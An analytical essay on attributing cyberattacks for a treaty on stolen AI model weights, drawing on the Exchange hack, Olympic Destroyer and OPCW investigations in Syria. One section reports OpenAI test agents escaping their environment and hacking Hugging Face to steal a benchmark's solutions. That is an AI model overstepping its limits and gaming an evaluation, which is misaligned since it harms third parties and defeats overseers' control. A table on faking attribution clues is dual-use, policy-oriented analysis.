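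Even the American and British statements don't show which government was surer, because the American one gave a level of confidence and the British one gave a probability. On the scale that British intelligence analysts use, "almost certain" means at least 95%. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was less sure about Hafnium itself, judging it "highly likely" (roughly 80–90%) that the group was associated with the Chinese state. A common scale in the treaty would let readers of a joint notice compare how sure each government was.

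The members of the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, also differed in whom they blamed. Soesanto notes that Canada and Australia named the MSS itself, while New Zealand, like Britain, referred to state-sponsored actors. He suggests that Canada and Australia meant only the first wave of break-ins, while Britain and New Zealand also counted the Chinese groups that followed. In its own statement the same day, Japan did not mention Exchange but blamed the Chinese government for a different group, APT40. Soesanto thinks this was probably because Japan had just 194 vulnerable Exchange servers, against 167,055 worldwide.

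The news coverage missed much of this. Soesanto lists several large American outlets that said NATO had condemned Chinese hacking, when it had condemned malicious cyber activity in general. The White House had encouraged that reading by announcing that NATO and the EU were joining it in "exposing and criticizing" China's activities. If a joint notice of stolen weights leaked, readers would probably attribute its strongest accusation to every signatory, and a cautious government that foresaw this might decline to sign.

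### Why the shared texts were weaker

The EU issued its declaration on behalf of all 27 member states, so each had to accept it or at least not object. Soesanto explains that the EU has no procedure for attributing an attack collectively. Its members differ widely in their ability to investigate, do not want to share classified intelligence with 26 other governments, and want to keep control of their own foreign policy. NATO's leaders had affirmed a month earlier that attribution is a "sovereign national prerogative".

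Under such a rule, governments tend to weaken the text until none of them objects. A government that has not seen the evidence has good reason to reject a sentence blaming the Chinese state, and one that depends on Chinese trade may reject it even after seeing the evidence. Governments that wanted the stronger sentence will usually accept a weaker one saying that the activity came from China, because they believe that too.

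Agreement on the stronger sentence also becomes less likely as more governments have to accept it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each government has a 95% chance of accepting it and decides independently. The chance that all of them accept it is 77% for five governments (0.95⁵) but only 25% for 27 (0.95²⁷). Real governments influence one another, so the true figures would differ, but in a treaty with fifty parties, it is unlikely that all of them would agree on a culprit.

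Shared evidence can produce firmer wording. The EU linked other espionage in Europe to APT40 and to another group, APT31. Among the Five Eyes, only Britain mentioned APT31. In January Germany had warned of a campaign by APT31, and in March Finland had publicly connected the group to a breach of its parliament. Some EU members therefore had their own evidence and did not have to rely on Washington's.

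Members could also go further than the common text. Estonia held the MSS responsible for the Exchange hack, and Romania said that APT40 was affiliated with China. Soesanto found no other EU member that publicly supported any part of the Five Eyes' accusation. He relied largely on foreign ministries' Twitter posts, and acknowledges that a ministry might have stayed silent there simply because it had already agreed to the EU's declaration. His evidence is therefore a better guide to which members were keen to accuse China than to which had doubts.

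James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, gave a commercial explanation. In Breaking Defense's *US Playing Long Game To Pressure China On Cyber Ops*, he said that some people in Europe and the United States wanted to do business with China and disliked taking action against it. He thought Germany, acting alone, would not have agreed to what NATO had said.

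### China's reply and the missing penalties

China's foreign ministry dismissed the accusations as "groundless" and "out of thin air", and accused the United States of worse. Soesanto notes that the ministry's spokesman answered questions about the American and allied claims on 20 July but did not mention the EU's declaration. CGTN (2021), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported that China's mission in Brussels did respond to the EU and NATO. The ministry also seems to have ignored Japan, which had blamed the Chinese government directly, so the EU's cautious wording is probably not the only reason the ministry did not mention its declaration.

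Norway's experience also gives reason to doubt that cautious wording prevents a quarrel. Its government said only that hackers had breached its parliament "from China", but it also summoned the Chinese ambassador. The Chinese embassy replied that it was waiting for evidence and opposed baseless allegations. A state suspected of stealing model weights could also demand evidence after a notice, and the notifying state's allies would struggle to answer if they had never seen it.

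The United States imposed no sanctions over the Exchange hack that day, although it had sanctioned Russia in April when it blamed Russian intelligence for the SolarWinds espionage campaign. It announced charges against four MSS hackers, but for APT40's activities between 2011 and 2018. Breaking Defense reports that Global Times threatened retaliation if Washington imposed sanctions or launched cyberattacks. As with distillation five years later, China threatened to respond to further action rather than to the accusation itself.

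Herb Lin, a cyber policy scholar at Stanford University, argued that the statements were still worth making. "The fact that something is symbolic doesn't mean it's worthless", he told Breaking Defense. He said the United States had never before persuaded so many Western allies to condemn such an operation. He thought China had been trying to appear unthreatening to the West and now knew it had failed. Lewis saw the statements as an early move in a longer campaign and said economic penalties were already starting to pressure China.

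Mike Rogers, the senior Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, wrote to President Biden that the United States' failure to punish China as it had punished Russia created an "unacceptable double standard". Lin acknowledged that many people, himself included, wanted a response with "more teeth", but warned that harsh measures could damage cooperation with China in other areas.

Others found fault with the accusation itself. Bütikofer, a German member of the European Parliament, complained in *Borrell statement / malicious cyber activities from China* that the EU had weakened the joint effort by failing to agree with Washington on whom to blame. Carnegie Endowment's *What Makes This Attribution of Chinese Hacking Different* (2021) also warned that differences between the partners could weaken their response. Beecroft (2021), in *To Condemn Chinese Hacks, Hate the Game Not Just the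 Players*, argued that China can easily dismiss an accusation as political unless the accusers say which agreed rule it has broken. He wanted them to cite the UN norms that China had endorsed, including the 2015 norm on the use of a state's territory.

Beecroft overlooks how close the EU came to doing this. In its declaration, the EU said the activities contradicted norms endorsed by all UN members and urged China not to allow them on its territory. China's foreign ministry did not engage with the argument, but a single declaration, issued on a day when the United States made many accusations, is a weak test of Beecroft's idea. Lin's case also depends on how much the allies agreed on. They agreed that the hacking was unacceptable, but neither the EU nor NATO said the Chinese state was behind it.

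### Charges four years later

On 8 July 2025, almost four years after the allies' statements, the Justice Department unsealed charges against two Chinese citizens, Xu Zewei and Zhang Yu, over the Exchange hack itself. Italian police had arrested Xu in Milan five days earlier, and he appeared in a Houston court in April 2026, according to the Justice Department's *Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker Extradited from Italy*. He denies any involvement and says the police arrested the wrong man, The Record reports. Zhang is still at large, and in October 2026 the State Department was offering up to $10 million for information about him, according to Cluley's *$10 million bounty offered for Chinese Hafnium hacker*.

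Prosecutors make a much stronger claim about the Chinese government than the White House did in 2021. They allege that officers of the MSS's Shanghai bureau directed Xu, who worked for a private company, and told him which targets and mailboxes to go after in some of his intrusions. If a court accepts this, his hacking would probably count as an act of China under Article 8 of the articles on state responsibility. Hackers described only as "affiliated" might or might not have met that test. After a weight theft, the notifying state might likewise know only that the thieves had some link to a government, and learn years later that the government had given the orders. A treaty should let the notifying state strengthen or weaken its claim about that government's role.

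### An uneven practice

The variety of statements in July 2021 was not unusual. In a study for Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, Christina Rupp and Alexandra Paulus compared 164 official public attributions by four countries. The United States made 109 of them, Germany 32, Australia 17 and Japan six. These totals don't show which country suffered the most attacks, because a government may know the culprit and stay silent, as Australia did after the attack on its parliament.

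The attributions also varied in content. All of them gave details of the operation, but some named individuals working for a state body while others named only a hacking group. Only some mentioned evidence, and a few stated a level of confidence or likelihood. The permissive rule needs its clause on confidence levels because governments so rarely state their certainty voluntarily.

Rupp and Paulus found that the four countries increasingly coordinated with others. Sometimes they joined a common attribution, sometimes they supported another country's, with or without an assessment of their own, and sometimes they endorsed one afterwards. In *Opportunities for Public and Private Attribution of Cyber Operations*, a study by students at Indiana University, Derian-Toth, Walsh and colleagues (2021) found that small groups of countries make most attributions, and that coordinated attributions are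 more common among countries with alliances and intelligence-sharing agreements. Their data end in March 2020, and their use of English-language sources probably exaggerates the role of the Five Eyes.

### Salt Typhoon and the Czech foreign ministry

A fairly large group of states can agree on strong wording if reluctant states are free to stay out. On 27 August 2025, agencies from thirteen countries, including the Five Eyes, Germany, Italy, Japan and Spain, published a joint advisory on Chinese state-sponsored hackers who had broken into telecoms and other networks around the world. Security firms call the best-known of these hackers Salt Typhoon. The agencies named three Chinese companies that they said supplied China's intelligence services. EU and NATO members that did not take part could not veto the text.

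The advisory was still slow. On 13 November 2024, more than nine months earlier, the FBI and CISA had publicly blamed hackers affiliated with China for the telecoms intrusions. The agencies may have spent much of that time assembling the technical advice that fills most of the document, so the delay doesn't show that they disagreed about the culprit.

Acting alone, Czechia accused China in May 2025, holding APT31 responsible for a campaign against its foreign ministry that it traced back to 2022. NATO's *Statement of solidarity by the North Atlantic Council* (2025) said on 28 May that members "recognise" that the Czech government had attributed responsibility to China. The EU's supporting statement, *Cyber* (2025), reported that "Czechia determined" who was responsible. Both organisations supported Czechia but left the attribution to it.

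NATO is more willing to condemn Russia than China. In its *Statement of condemnation by the North Atlantic Council* (July 2025), members "strongly condemn Russia's malicious cyber activities", whereas in 2021 they only called on "all States, including China" to behave responsibly. But even in 2025, they attributed particular operations to Russia only by recognising individual members' statements.

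### Which allies would need the evidence

The Czech approach would suit a notice of stolen weights fairly well. The notifying state could name the suspect on its own authority, and allies could publicly recognise that it had done so. Allies would need little secret evidence to do this, because they would not be vouching for the conclusion. An ally that wanted to state the conclusion as its own would need to see enough evidence to test it, including how the investigators had ruled out a false flag.

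If the weights were stolen from an American developer, the United States would naturally consult its Five Eyes partners, with whom it already has secure ways to share intelligence. It might also have to consult the country where the weights were stored, or one whose servers the thief used to move the file, since those countries could hold evidence it lacked. Each country consulted would add to the risk of a leak.

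Allies would have less evidence to add to an attribution of stolen weights than they had in 2021. The Exchange hackers broke into servers in many countries, so governments could investigate breaches within their own borders. Britain's cyber agency advised more than 70 affected organisations, and Norway examined the breach of its own parliament. A theft of weights might leave traces in only one company's network, and allies would then rely on the same evidence as the notifying state unless their own spies had watched the thief.

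That affects how much their support should count. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a recipient starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the suspected state is guilty. It also thinks a government is four times as likely to accuse that state if it is guilty as if it is innocent. One accusation should raise the recipient's estimate to 80%. A second accusation based on independent evidence would raise it to 94%, but one based on the same evidence should leave it only a little above 80%. Allies should therefore say whether they have evidence of their own, as should a government that repeats a developer's accusation.

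### A deadline of days

A notifying state could not count on its allies agreeing within days on whom to name. In the Exchange case, the EU alone seems to have needed about three weeks to agree on a text, even though the text did not blame the Chinese government and the EU used a procedure that Soesanto describes as much quicker than the one for sanctions. The Five Eyes might move faster in an emergency. If the thief could use the model to attack them, they would have more reason to hurry than they had in July 2021, when most Exchange users had long since installed the fixes. But they would still have to wait for investigators to find a suspect.

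If a rule required the notice to name the suspected state within days, the notifying state would therefore usually have to give its own judgment before seeking its allies' support. Those allies might resent learning of the accusation at the same time as the suspected state, and might be slower to support a conclusion they'd had no chance to question. It would be better to send the technical warning by the deadline and name the suspected state in a later supplement.

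Each government could write its own entry in the supplement, recording who it judged responsible, how confident it was, and whether it had independent evidence. A government with no view could leave its entry blank. A cautious ally would then have no reason to weaken anyone else's wording. The suspected state would point to the blanks, but China could already see in July 2021 that the EU had said less than the United States.

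## Evidence that misleads, from Olympic Destroyer to Hugging Face

The governments that issued statements about the Exchange hack disagreed about how much to say, but none publicly doubted that the hackers were in China. Investigators are not always so sure of the country. In 2018 hackers attacked the Winter Olympics with malware they had altered to look North Korean. In July 2026 the AI company Hugging Face went about a week without knowing that its intruder was software belonging to another American company. Nobody stole model weights in either case, but the early evidence was misleading in the first and too thin to identify anyone in the second. A notice of stolen weights would be due while the evidence is still at that early stage.

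### Clues and how to fake them

Investigators seldom find one decisive clue, so they compare several kinds of evidence. An attacker who knows what they look for can tamper with most of it.

| Evidence | What investigators infer | How an attacker can mislead them |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Programs with the same unusual code may have the same author | Copy code from another group's known malware |
| Infrastructure | Servers, domain names and payments may lead to whoever rented them | Rent through resellers, pay in bitcoin or hijack someone else's machine |
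| Working hours | Regular hours suggest a time zone | Work at night or let programs run unattended |
| Targets | The choice of victims suggests who benefits | Attack extra victims that would interest another country |
| Secret intelligence | Intercepted messages or informants may reveal who gave the orders | Plant a false message or turn an informant |

Code is fairly easy to fake because security firms collect and share samples of it. Secret intelligence is much harder to fake, since the attacker would have to know which of its conversations someone was listening to. But governments are reluctant to share it, so a notice sent to every party would tend to contain the clues easiest to fake and leave out the best protection against fakes.

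### A North Korean fingerprint

On 9 February 2018, shortly before the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware shut down display screens, Wi-Fi and the Olympic website, so visitors could not print tickets. The program, which researchers named Olympic Destroyer, stole passwords, used them to spread from computer to computer and erased files on shared drives. *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry*, from the Moscow-based security firm Kaspersky's research blog Securelist, reports that it also disabled the ski gates and lifts at one resort.

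Within weeks, the evidence had pointed to three countries. Cisco researchers found techniques also used in NotPetya, an earlier attack that Western governments blamed on Russia. On 12 February the Israeli firm Intezer reported links to Chinese groups. The security firm Recorded Future found similarities to the malware of Lazarus, a group widely believed to be North Korean, but declined to name a culprit.

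The case against Lazarus looked the strongest. Olympic Destroyer erased files in nearly the same way as a Lazarus program, and one of its file names closely resembled names from the 2016 cyber theft from Bangladesh's central bank. On 13 February Kaspersky found stronger evidence in the Rich header, a hidden record that Microsoft's programming tools leave in most of the programs they build. It lists the tools used and how many components each produced. The header in Olympic Destroyer's file-erasing component exactly matched one in a Lazarus sample and matched no other file Kaspersky had seen.

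Kaspersky's analysts thought the match was too good to be true and did not publish it as an attribution. Other details didn't fit. Lazarus protected its programs with passwords of 30 characters or more, but the password here was "123". North Korea also had little obvious motive, because Kim Jong-un's sister was attending the ceremony.

The analysts then compared the header with the rest of the program. According to the header, the programmers had used Visual Studio 6, an old version of Microsoft's toolset. But the program referred to a Windows component that did not exist when that version came out, and it began with startup code that only the 2010 version produces. Securelist concluded that someone had copied the header from a Lazarus file.

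A second sample supported this. Its timestamp suggested that the attackers had built it at 10:42 GMT on the day of the attack, more than an hour and a half after the first computers failed. They had removed a 60-minute delay, and this time the header was genuine. They had probably been in a hurry and forgotten to forge it. (Timestamps can be forged too, so this is weaker evidence than the mismatched code.)

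The servers were no more help. Kaspersky traced the malware's traffic to a machine in Argentina, which someone had bought from a Bulgarian reseller. The buyer had connected through a Norwegian internet address belonging to a commercial service that hides its customers' locations. A related domain name had a Swedish address and telephone number, and its contact email also appeared in the records of a small network in Kazakhstan, where the trail ended. A notice of stolen weights that listed these locations would have mentioned five countries, none of which has been a serious suspect.

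### The wait for an official accusation

On 8 March 2018, Kaspersky published findings showing that the Lazarus fingerprint was false, but it did not claim to know who had forged it. It noted that the attackers had used hosting services favoured by Sofacy, a Russian-language group, and warned that someone might be framing Sofacy as well. As a Moscow company, Kaspersky had obvious reasons not to accuse the Russian state. Still, anyone with the files could check its evidence of forgery, and Cisco's researchers reached similar conclusions about the misleading clues.

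Unnamed American intelligence sources had already told reporters that Russian military spies were behind the attack and had tried to look North Korean. ITPro's *Kaspersky* (2018) includes a report of this claim from 26 February, 17 days after the attack. Kaspersky's analysts complained that nobody could verify such stories. Britain did not formally blame Russia until 19 October 2020, two years and eight months after the attack, according to the references in CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*.

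If the anonymous sources described their agencies' views accurately, the United States had a suspect within three weeks and spent the rest of the delay deciding to say so. A duty to name the suspect could have shortened the wait considerably. But other countries would then have received a notice naming Russia while the malware on their own computers still seemed to come from North Korea. They would have had to decide whether to trust the notice over that evidence, without being able to check its conclusion.

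Kaspersky could expose the forgery because it had the malware itself and access to an affected server. Recipients of a weight breach notice could do similar checks if the notifying state attached any malicious files it had found. There might be few such files, because someone stealing weights would prefer to leave nothing behind. Whoever attacked the Olympics wanted the attack to be noticed, and did not even make the malware erase its own components. For a weight thief, a false flag is a precaution in case the theft is discovered.

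### How much a planted clue changes

The effect of a possible forgery is easy to calculate, though the numbers here are invented. Suppose a model's weights are stolen, and investigators initially put the chance that state B did it at 60%, state C at 25% and a criminal gang at 15%. They then find that the thief left behind code that B's hackers have used before. They estimate that B would leave such code in 80% of its thefts, C in 5% and criminals in 10%.

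To update the first estimates, they multiply each by the chance that the suspect would leave the code, then divide each product by the total of all three. For B, this is 0.48 divided by 0.5075, or about 95%. If C were known to imitate others and would plant B's code in 40% of its thefts, the total would rise to 0.595 and the estimate for B would fall to about 81%.

| Suspect | Before the code | After, if C rarely leaves B's code | After, if C often plants it |
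|---|---|---|---|
| State B | 60% | 95% | 81% |
| State C | 25% | 2% | 17% |
| Criminals | 15% | 3% | 3% |

The code is identical in both cases, but the chance that B is innocent rises from about one in twenty to almost one in five, only because the investigators' opinion of C is different. Two competent agencies with the same files could therefore send notices with different levels of confidence, and readers would not know why unless each agency said how likely it thought a false flag was.

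More evidence of the same sort may not help. Suppose investigators also find that the thief used a server in B, and that this clue is as strong as the first. If nobody plants evidence, the two clues together make it 99% likely that B is guilty. But a careful forger would plant both. If C does so in 40% of its thefts, the probability that B is guilty is about 79%, slightly lower than the 81% from the code alone, because B leaves both clues only 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). An intercepted message that C could not have faked would be far more useful. If such a message were 30 times as likely to turn up when B was guilty as when anyone else was, it would raise the 81% to 99%.

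### Suspects who hide behind one another

In *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2019) describe a case much like the theft of model weights. Someone steals secret plans for a fighter jet from an American contractor, and the intrusion seems to come from China, but others could easily have made it look that way. The three scholars argue for harsh retaliation when the origin of an attack is clear and restraint when it isn't. They give the mathematics in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020).

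Their model has one defender and several potential attackers. In each round, at most one attacker gets an opportunity to attack and decides whether to take it. The defender sees only a signal, meaning all its evidence about whether there was an attack and who was behind it, and then decides whether to retaliate and against whom. It can make three mistakes: raising a false alarm, missing an attack, or blaming the wrong attacker.

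An attacker gains *x* from attacking and loses 1 if the defender retaliates against it. The defender gains *y* by retaliating against the guilty party, but its payoff from hitting an innocent one is *y* − 1, which is negative. If *β* is the probability that a suspect is guilty, retaliation has an expected payoff of *y* − (1 − *β*), so the defender retaliates only when

*β* > 1 − *y*.

If *y* is 0.25, for example, it must be more than 75% sure. An attacker attacks only when *x* is greater than the amount by which attacking raises its chance of suffering retaliation.

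The blame game described earlier had a single attacker. When there are several and one attacks more often, the defender suspects it more after every incident and the others less, so the others can attack more safely. Baliga and colleagues cite the Olympic attack as an example. North Korea was already notorious for hacking Sony Pictures, which made it a convenient country for Russia to hide behind. When the model is extended to allow imitation, attackers most often mimic states that are aggressive or whose attacks are easy to recognise.

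Better detection can then make matters worse, as Baliga and colleagues show with an imaginary case. Iran is the defender, and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the potential attackers. In each round, it is equally likely that Israel has an opportunity to attack, that Saudi Arabia has one, or that neither does. Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure who attacked. The table gives the chance of each signal.

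| Who attacks | Iran notices nothing | Signs look Israeli | Signs look Saudi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, with Iran's old sensors | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Israel, with the new sensors | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Saudi Arabia, with either | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

With the old sensors, Israel uses 80% of its opportunities to attack and Saudi Arabia uses 50%. When the signs look Israeli, Iran is 76% sure of Israel and retaliates. Saudi-looking signs can only come from Saudi Arabia, so Iran retaliates after those too.

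The new sensors detect every Israeli attack that Iran used to miss, but these attacks look Saudi. An attack that looks Saudi is now only 38% likely to be Saudi, so Iran stops retaliating after such attacks, and Saudi Arabia can attack at every opportunity. Some Saudi attacks look Israeli, which lowers the probability that an Israeli-looking attack is Israeli to 62%. Iran stops retaliating after those as well, so Israel can also attack without facing retaliation. The chance of an attack in a given round rises from 43% to 67%, even though Iran's detection has improved.

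Better detection does not usually have this effect. The model predicts more deterrence whenever the newly noticed attacks are as easy to attribute as the old ones. The danger comes from noticing attacks that the defender confuses with somebody else's. For example, an AI developer might install monitors that catch large outgoing transfers and discover thefts it would once have missed. The thieves who used to escape notice are probably the most skilled, and they are likely to be good at hiding their identity too.

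The result in the Iranian example is sensitive to the numbers chosen, because Iran starts barely above its threshold, at 76% against 75%. The example proves that the effect is possible but doesn't show how common it is. Baliga and colleagues also assume that a defender who knew the culprit would always benefit from retaliating, but after the OPM theft the United States was fairly sure of the culprit and still preferred not to accuse it.

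They also find that a defender may do better by committing in advance to how it will respond. It should promise to respond more strongly to some attacks, but perhaps less strongly where attribution is especially ambiguous. A treaty rule about naming would be such a commitment. Accusation is a mild form of retaliation, so this result favours a rule that takes account of the level of confidence in the attribution over one that requires naming a state after every theft.

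In the model, waiting for near certainty can encourage attacks. Suppose the United States learns to recognise a snippet of code that only North Korea uses. An attack from North Korean servers without the snippet now looks less likely to be North Korea's, so the United States retaliates less readily. In the model's numerical example, the chance of a North Korean attack rises from 25% to 33%.

### Hugging Face and the missing culprit

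Sometimes no state is involved. In 1998 the Pentagon found intruders in its military networks while the United States was preparing for possible action in Iraq. Investigators first blamed Iraq, and the government sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to originate. The intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel, as Baliga and colleagues recount.

Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models and datasets, was more careful in 2026. On 16 July, in *Security incident disclosure* (Hugging Face, 2026), it announced that an intruder had reached some internal datasets and stolen several credentials, and that "an autonomous AI agent system" had carried out the intrusion from end to end. It did not know which model the agents used, or even whether it was a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or one that anybody could download. It reported the intrusion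 to law enforcement and did not name a suspect.

The agents belonged to OpenAI. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) explained that it had been testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability, without the safeguards it applies to its public products. The models escaped their test environment, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the benchmark's solutions, and hacked into it to get them. The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026) dates the hacking to 9–13 July.

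OpenAI discovered its role almost by accident. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the events from a talk the company gave in August. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, OpenAI got in touch to ask whether OpenAI itself had been affected. On 19 July, OpenAI began investigating a break-in on its own systems. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials it had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them.

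If a treaty had covered this intrusion and required a suspect within 72 hours of the disclosure, the deadline would have passed on 19 July, a day too early to name the right one. It would have passed even sooner if counted from when Hugging Face detected the intrusion, earlier that week. An official who had to name a suspect might well have chosen a state, because the intruder had stolen credentials, moved through several of the company's systems over a weekend and used previously unknown software flaws. Eight months earlier, Anthropic had also blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group for an espionage campaign run largely by AI. The US government could therefore have accused China of an intrusion that a San Francisco company had carried out.

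No official appears to have made that guess, and the draft rule suggested earlier would not have required a government without a suspect to make one. But a form with a compulsory box for the suspect would pressure officials to guess, so it should accept "unknown" as an answer.

Hugging Face learned the truth because the party responsible came forward. A state that had stolen weights would be unlikely to do so, and might not even know it was responsible. Reuters' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weakness 2 months before hack* (2026) reports that outside researchers have since linked other incidents to OpenAI's agents. In one, involving the software repository RubyGems, OpenAI employees realised that their AI was responsible only after an outside group had found the activity. If a government's own test agents escaped and copied a foreign developer's weights, the government could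 sincerely deny the theft and be wrong.

Drafters would have to decide whether a state "carried out" such a theft. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objected to describing OpenAI's models as if they had acted alone. "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards", he said in WVPE's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* (2026). By his reasoning, a government that ran agents without safeguards would be responsible for what they took, even if nobody had ordered the theft.

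### AI agents and the usual clues

Several of the usual clues are less useful when software does the hacking. Agents have no working day, so investigators can't infer a time zone from when they are active. Agents can also write new code for each target, so investigators have less to match against old samples. Hugging Face's intruder worked from many short-lived environments and kept moving its control servers between public services. OpenAI later found that the agents had also used other people's accounts, one of them as a relay, so anyone tracing the traffic would have reached an uninvolved account holder first.

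Lee (2026), in *Dark models*, argues that hackers' choice of model matters too. He works on technology and geopolitics at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Anthropic and OpenAI can see hackers misusing their models and sometimes report it. The Chinese companies whose models have become popular with hackers do not report such incidents, he says. When hackers run an open model on their own machines, its developer cannot see the misuse.

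His main example is an intrusion in Taiwan in early July 2026. Over four days, up to eight agents mapped 21 government systems, took over at least 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. Someone had built the tool from two freely available agent frameworks, so its methods are little help in identifying who used it. Dream, the Israeli firm that analysed it, could not tell which model it used. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the intrusion but did not say who was behind it.

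Lee's argument applies better to the tools than to the people behind them. He also describes QTFY, a Chinese contractor group whose hacking platforms the US Justice Department seized in August 2026. Its clients included China's security ministry, and it used central domains to coordinate its scanning. A group that switches to AI agents still needs someone to pay it and tell it what to steal, and spies can learn about those payments and instructions as they did before.

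AI also helps investigators. Hugging Face used it to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, and says this took hours instead of the usual days. The analysis showed what the intruder had done and which of its actions were decoys, but not who had sent it.

Agents may have recognisable habits. In September 2026 an independent researcher found that someone had hijacked two Hugging Face accounts in May and used them to probe the site. Tom Hegel of the security firm SentinelOne told Reuters that the activity matched the behaviour of OpenAI's agents "to a tee". He could make the comparison because investigators had already described that behaviour in detail.

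A developer whose weights were stolen could provide a similar description of its own model. If the notifying state included it in the notice, other countries would have some chance of recognising the stolen copy when someone used it against them. The thief could retrain the model to disguise its usual behaviour. The thief could also pass the file to others, so a match would identify the model but not who was running it.

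## Chemical weapons inspections in Syria

Early evidence about a hack can point to the wrong country, which is a reason to keep suspicions out of the notice and let a separate body name the culprit later. Governments tried something similar with chemical weapons in Syria. From 2014 one group of inspectors determined whether anyone had used them, and from 2015 a second group tried to identify who had. Russia, Syria's ally, ended the second group after about two years.

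### Inspectors who could not name a culprit

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) monitors the treaty that bans these weapons. In April 2014, after repeated allegations of chemical attacks in Syria's civil war, its director-general announced a fact-finding mission. The OPCW says the mission's mandate does not include identifying who was responsible. Article IX of the treaty separately allows OPCW inspectors to investigate whether a member state has used a chemical weapon, according to the International Peace Institute (2017), a New York think tank.

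OPCW (2014) reported that Syria's government consented to the mission and agreed to its terms of reference. The government also used the mission, reporting an alleged attack in Al-Yarmouk in October 2017, but the inspectors found no reasonable grounds to conclude that it had happened. The government would probably have been less willing to admit inspectors who could accuse it, and it later refused access to a team that could. But other investigators had already blamed it for several attacks by then, so the refusal doesn't show whether it would have refused such a team in 2014.

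By April 2024 the mission had examined 74 alleged uses of chemical weapons and found that 20 had occurred or probably occurred. Most involved chlorine, and three involved the nerve agent sarin. The inspectors interviewed casualties and doctors and collected blood and soil samples, which they split between laboratories that worked independently of one another, so one laboratory's error or bias could not decide the result.

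### The joint mechanism and the vetoes

On 7 August 2015 the UN Security Council, including Russia, voted unanimously to create the Joint Investigative Mechanism, run by the UN and the OPCW. According to the UN's *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Resolution 2235 (2015)* (2015), its task was to identify "to the greatest extent feasible" the people, groups or governments involved in the chemical attacks, including as sponsors.

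The mechanism attributed six attacks, which OPCW members later listed in *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018). It blamed Syria's armed forces for three attacks in 2014 and 2015, and the Syrian state for releasing sarin at Khan Shaykhun on 4 April 2017. It blamed Islamic State for attacks at Marea in 2015 and Um-Housh in 2016. Blaming both sides should have helped the investigators look impartial, but it did not protect them from their opponents.

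The mechanism blamed Syria in August and October 2016, but Russia did not turn against it then, and the Council renewed its mandate that year, though late. Uruguay's ambassador later recalled that the mechanism could not operate for six months and lost many experienced staff. The mandate came up for renewal again in autumn 2017, when the Khan Shaykhun report was due.

| Date | Proposal | For | Against | Abstained | Result |
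|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2017 | Renew for a year | 11 | 2 | 2 | Russian veto |
| 16 November 2017 | Renew for a year (US draft) | 11 | 2 | 2 | Russian veto |
| 16 November 2017 | Renew with different methods (Russian draft) | 4 | 7 | 4 | Too few votes |
| 17 November 2017 | Renew for 30 days (Japanese draft) | 12 | 2 | 1 | Russian veto |

Russia first vetoed the renewal of the Joint Investigative Mechanism's mandate two days before the mechanism issued its report. Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, said the Council should read the report before deciding, and that Russia would accept incontrovertible evidence of guilt, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Renew Mandate of Joint Investigative Mechanism*. The mechanism then reported that it was "confident" Syria was responsible, according to The Trench's *Syria stands formally accused*. Russia rejected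 the finding.

Some of Russia's criticisms had merit. The investigators had not visited Khan Shaykhun, citing security and the time that had passed, and Russia complained that they lacked a full chain of custody for their evidence. China and Egypt also wanted site visits. Ethiopia had doubts about the conclusions but voted for renewal. Russia's draft, described in the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt 2 Draft Resolutions*, would have sent investigators to Khan Shaykhun and to the air base under suspicion.

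But Russia also vetoed Japan's proposal, which would have extended the mechanism for 30 days while the Secretary-General proposed improvements to its structure and methods. Nebenzia replied that he had warned the Council he could not support a brief extension, and that any renewal had to correct the flaws. If Russia's concern had been only about methods, it would have lost little by allowing a month to work on them. The mandate expired at midnight on 17 November.

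### What the separation protected

The fact-finding mission continued because it operated under the director-general's own authority and did not need the Council to renew it. In June 2018 it reported that attackers had very likely used sarin and chlorine at Ltamenah in March 2017. But it could not identify the attackers, and nobody else had an international mandate to do so. The OPCW's director-general called this a "major gap", according to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame*.

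The mission also preserved evidence. In April 2017 it received the remains of a gas cylinder from the town of Kafr Zeita, and the OPCW kept them on its premises. Investigators examined them years later and in January 2026 attributed the attack to the Syrian air force. After a theft of weights, someone could similarly preserve the developer's logs and any malicious files, even if governments could not agree on who should examine them.

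The separation did not stop governments from reaching their own conclusions first. The United States attacked a Syrian air base within days of the Khan Shaykhun attack, more than six months before the mechanism reported. Nebenzia cited the strike as evidence that the United States had decided Syria was guilty before the investigation finished. If a treaty kept the suspect's name out of notices but let governments announce it elsewhere, the separate body would often have to investigate a state that others had already accused.

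### A vote instead of a veto

No member has a veto in the OPCW, where a decision of this kind needs two-thirds of the votes cast. On 27 June 2018, members voted 82 to 24 for a British-led proposal that gave the organisation its own power to identify perpetrators in Syria (Oman Observer, *OPCW can now identify users of toxic arms*, 2018). None of the five amendments proposed by other members got more than 23 votes, according to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute. In *Statement by Mr G.V. Kalamanov* (2018), the head of Russia's delegation expressed "categorical disagreement" and objected to politicising the organisation.

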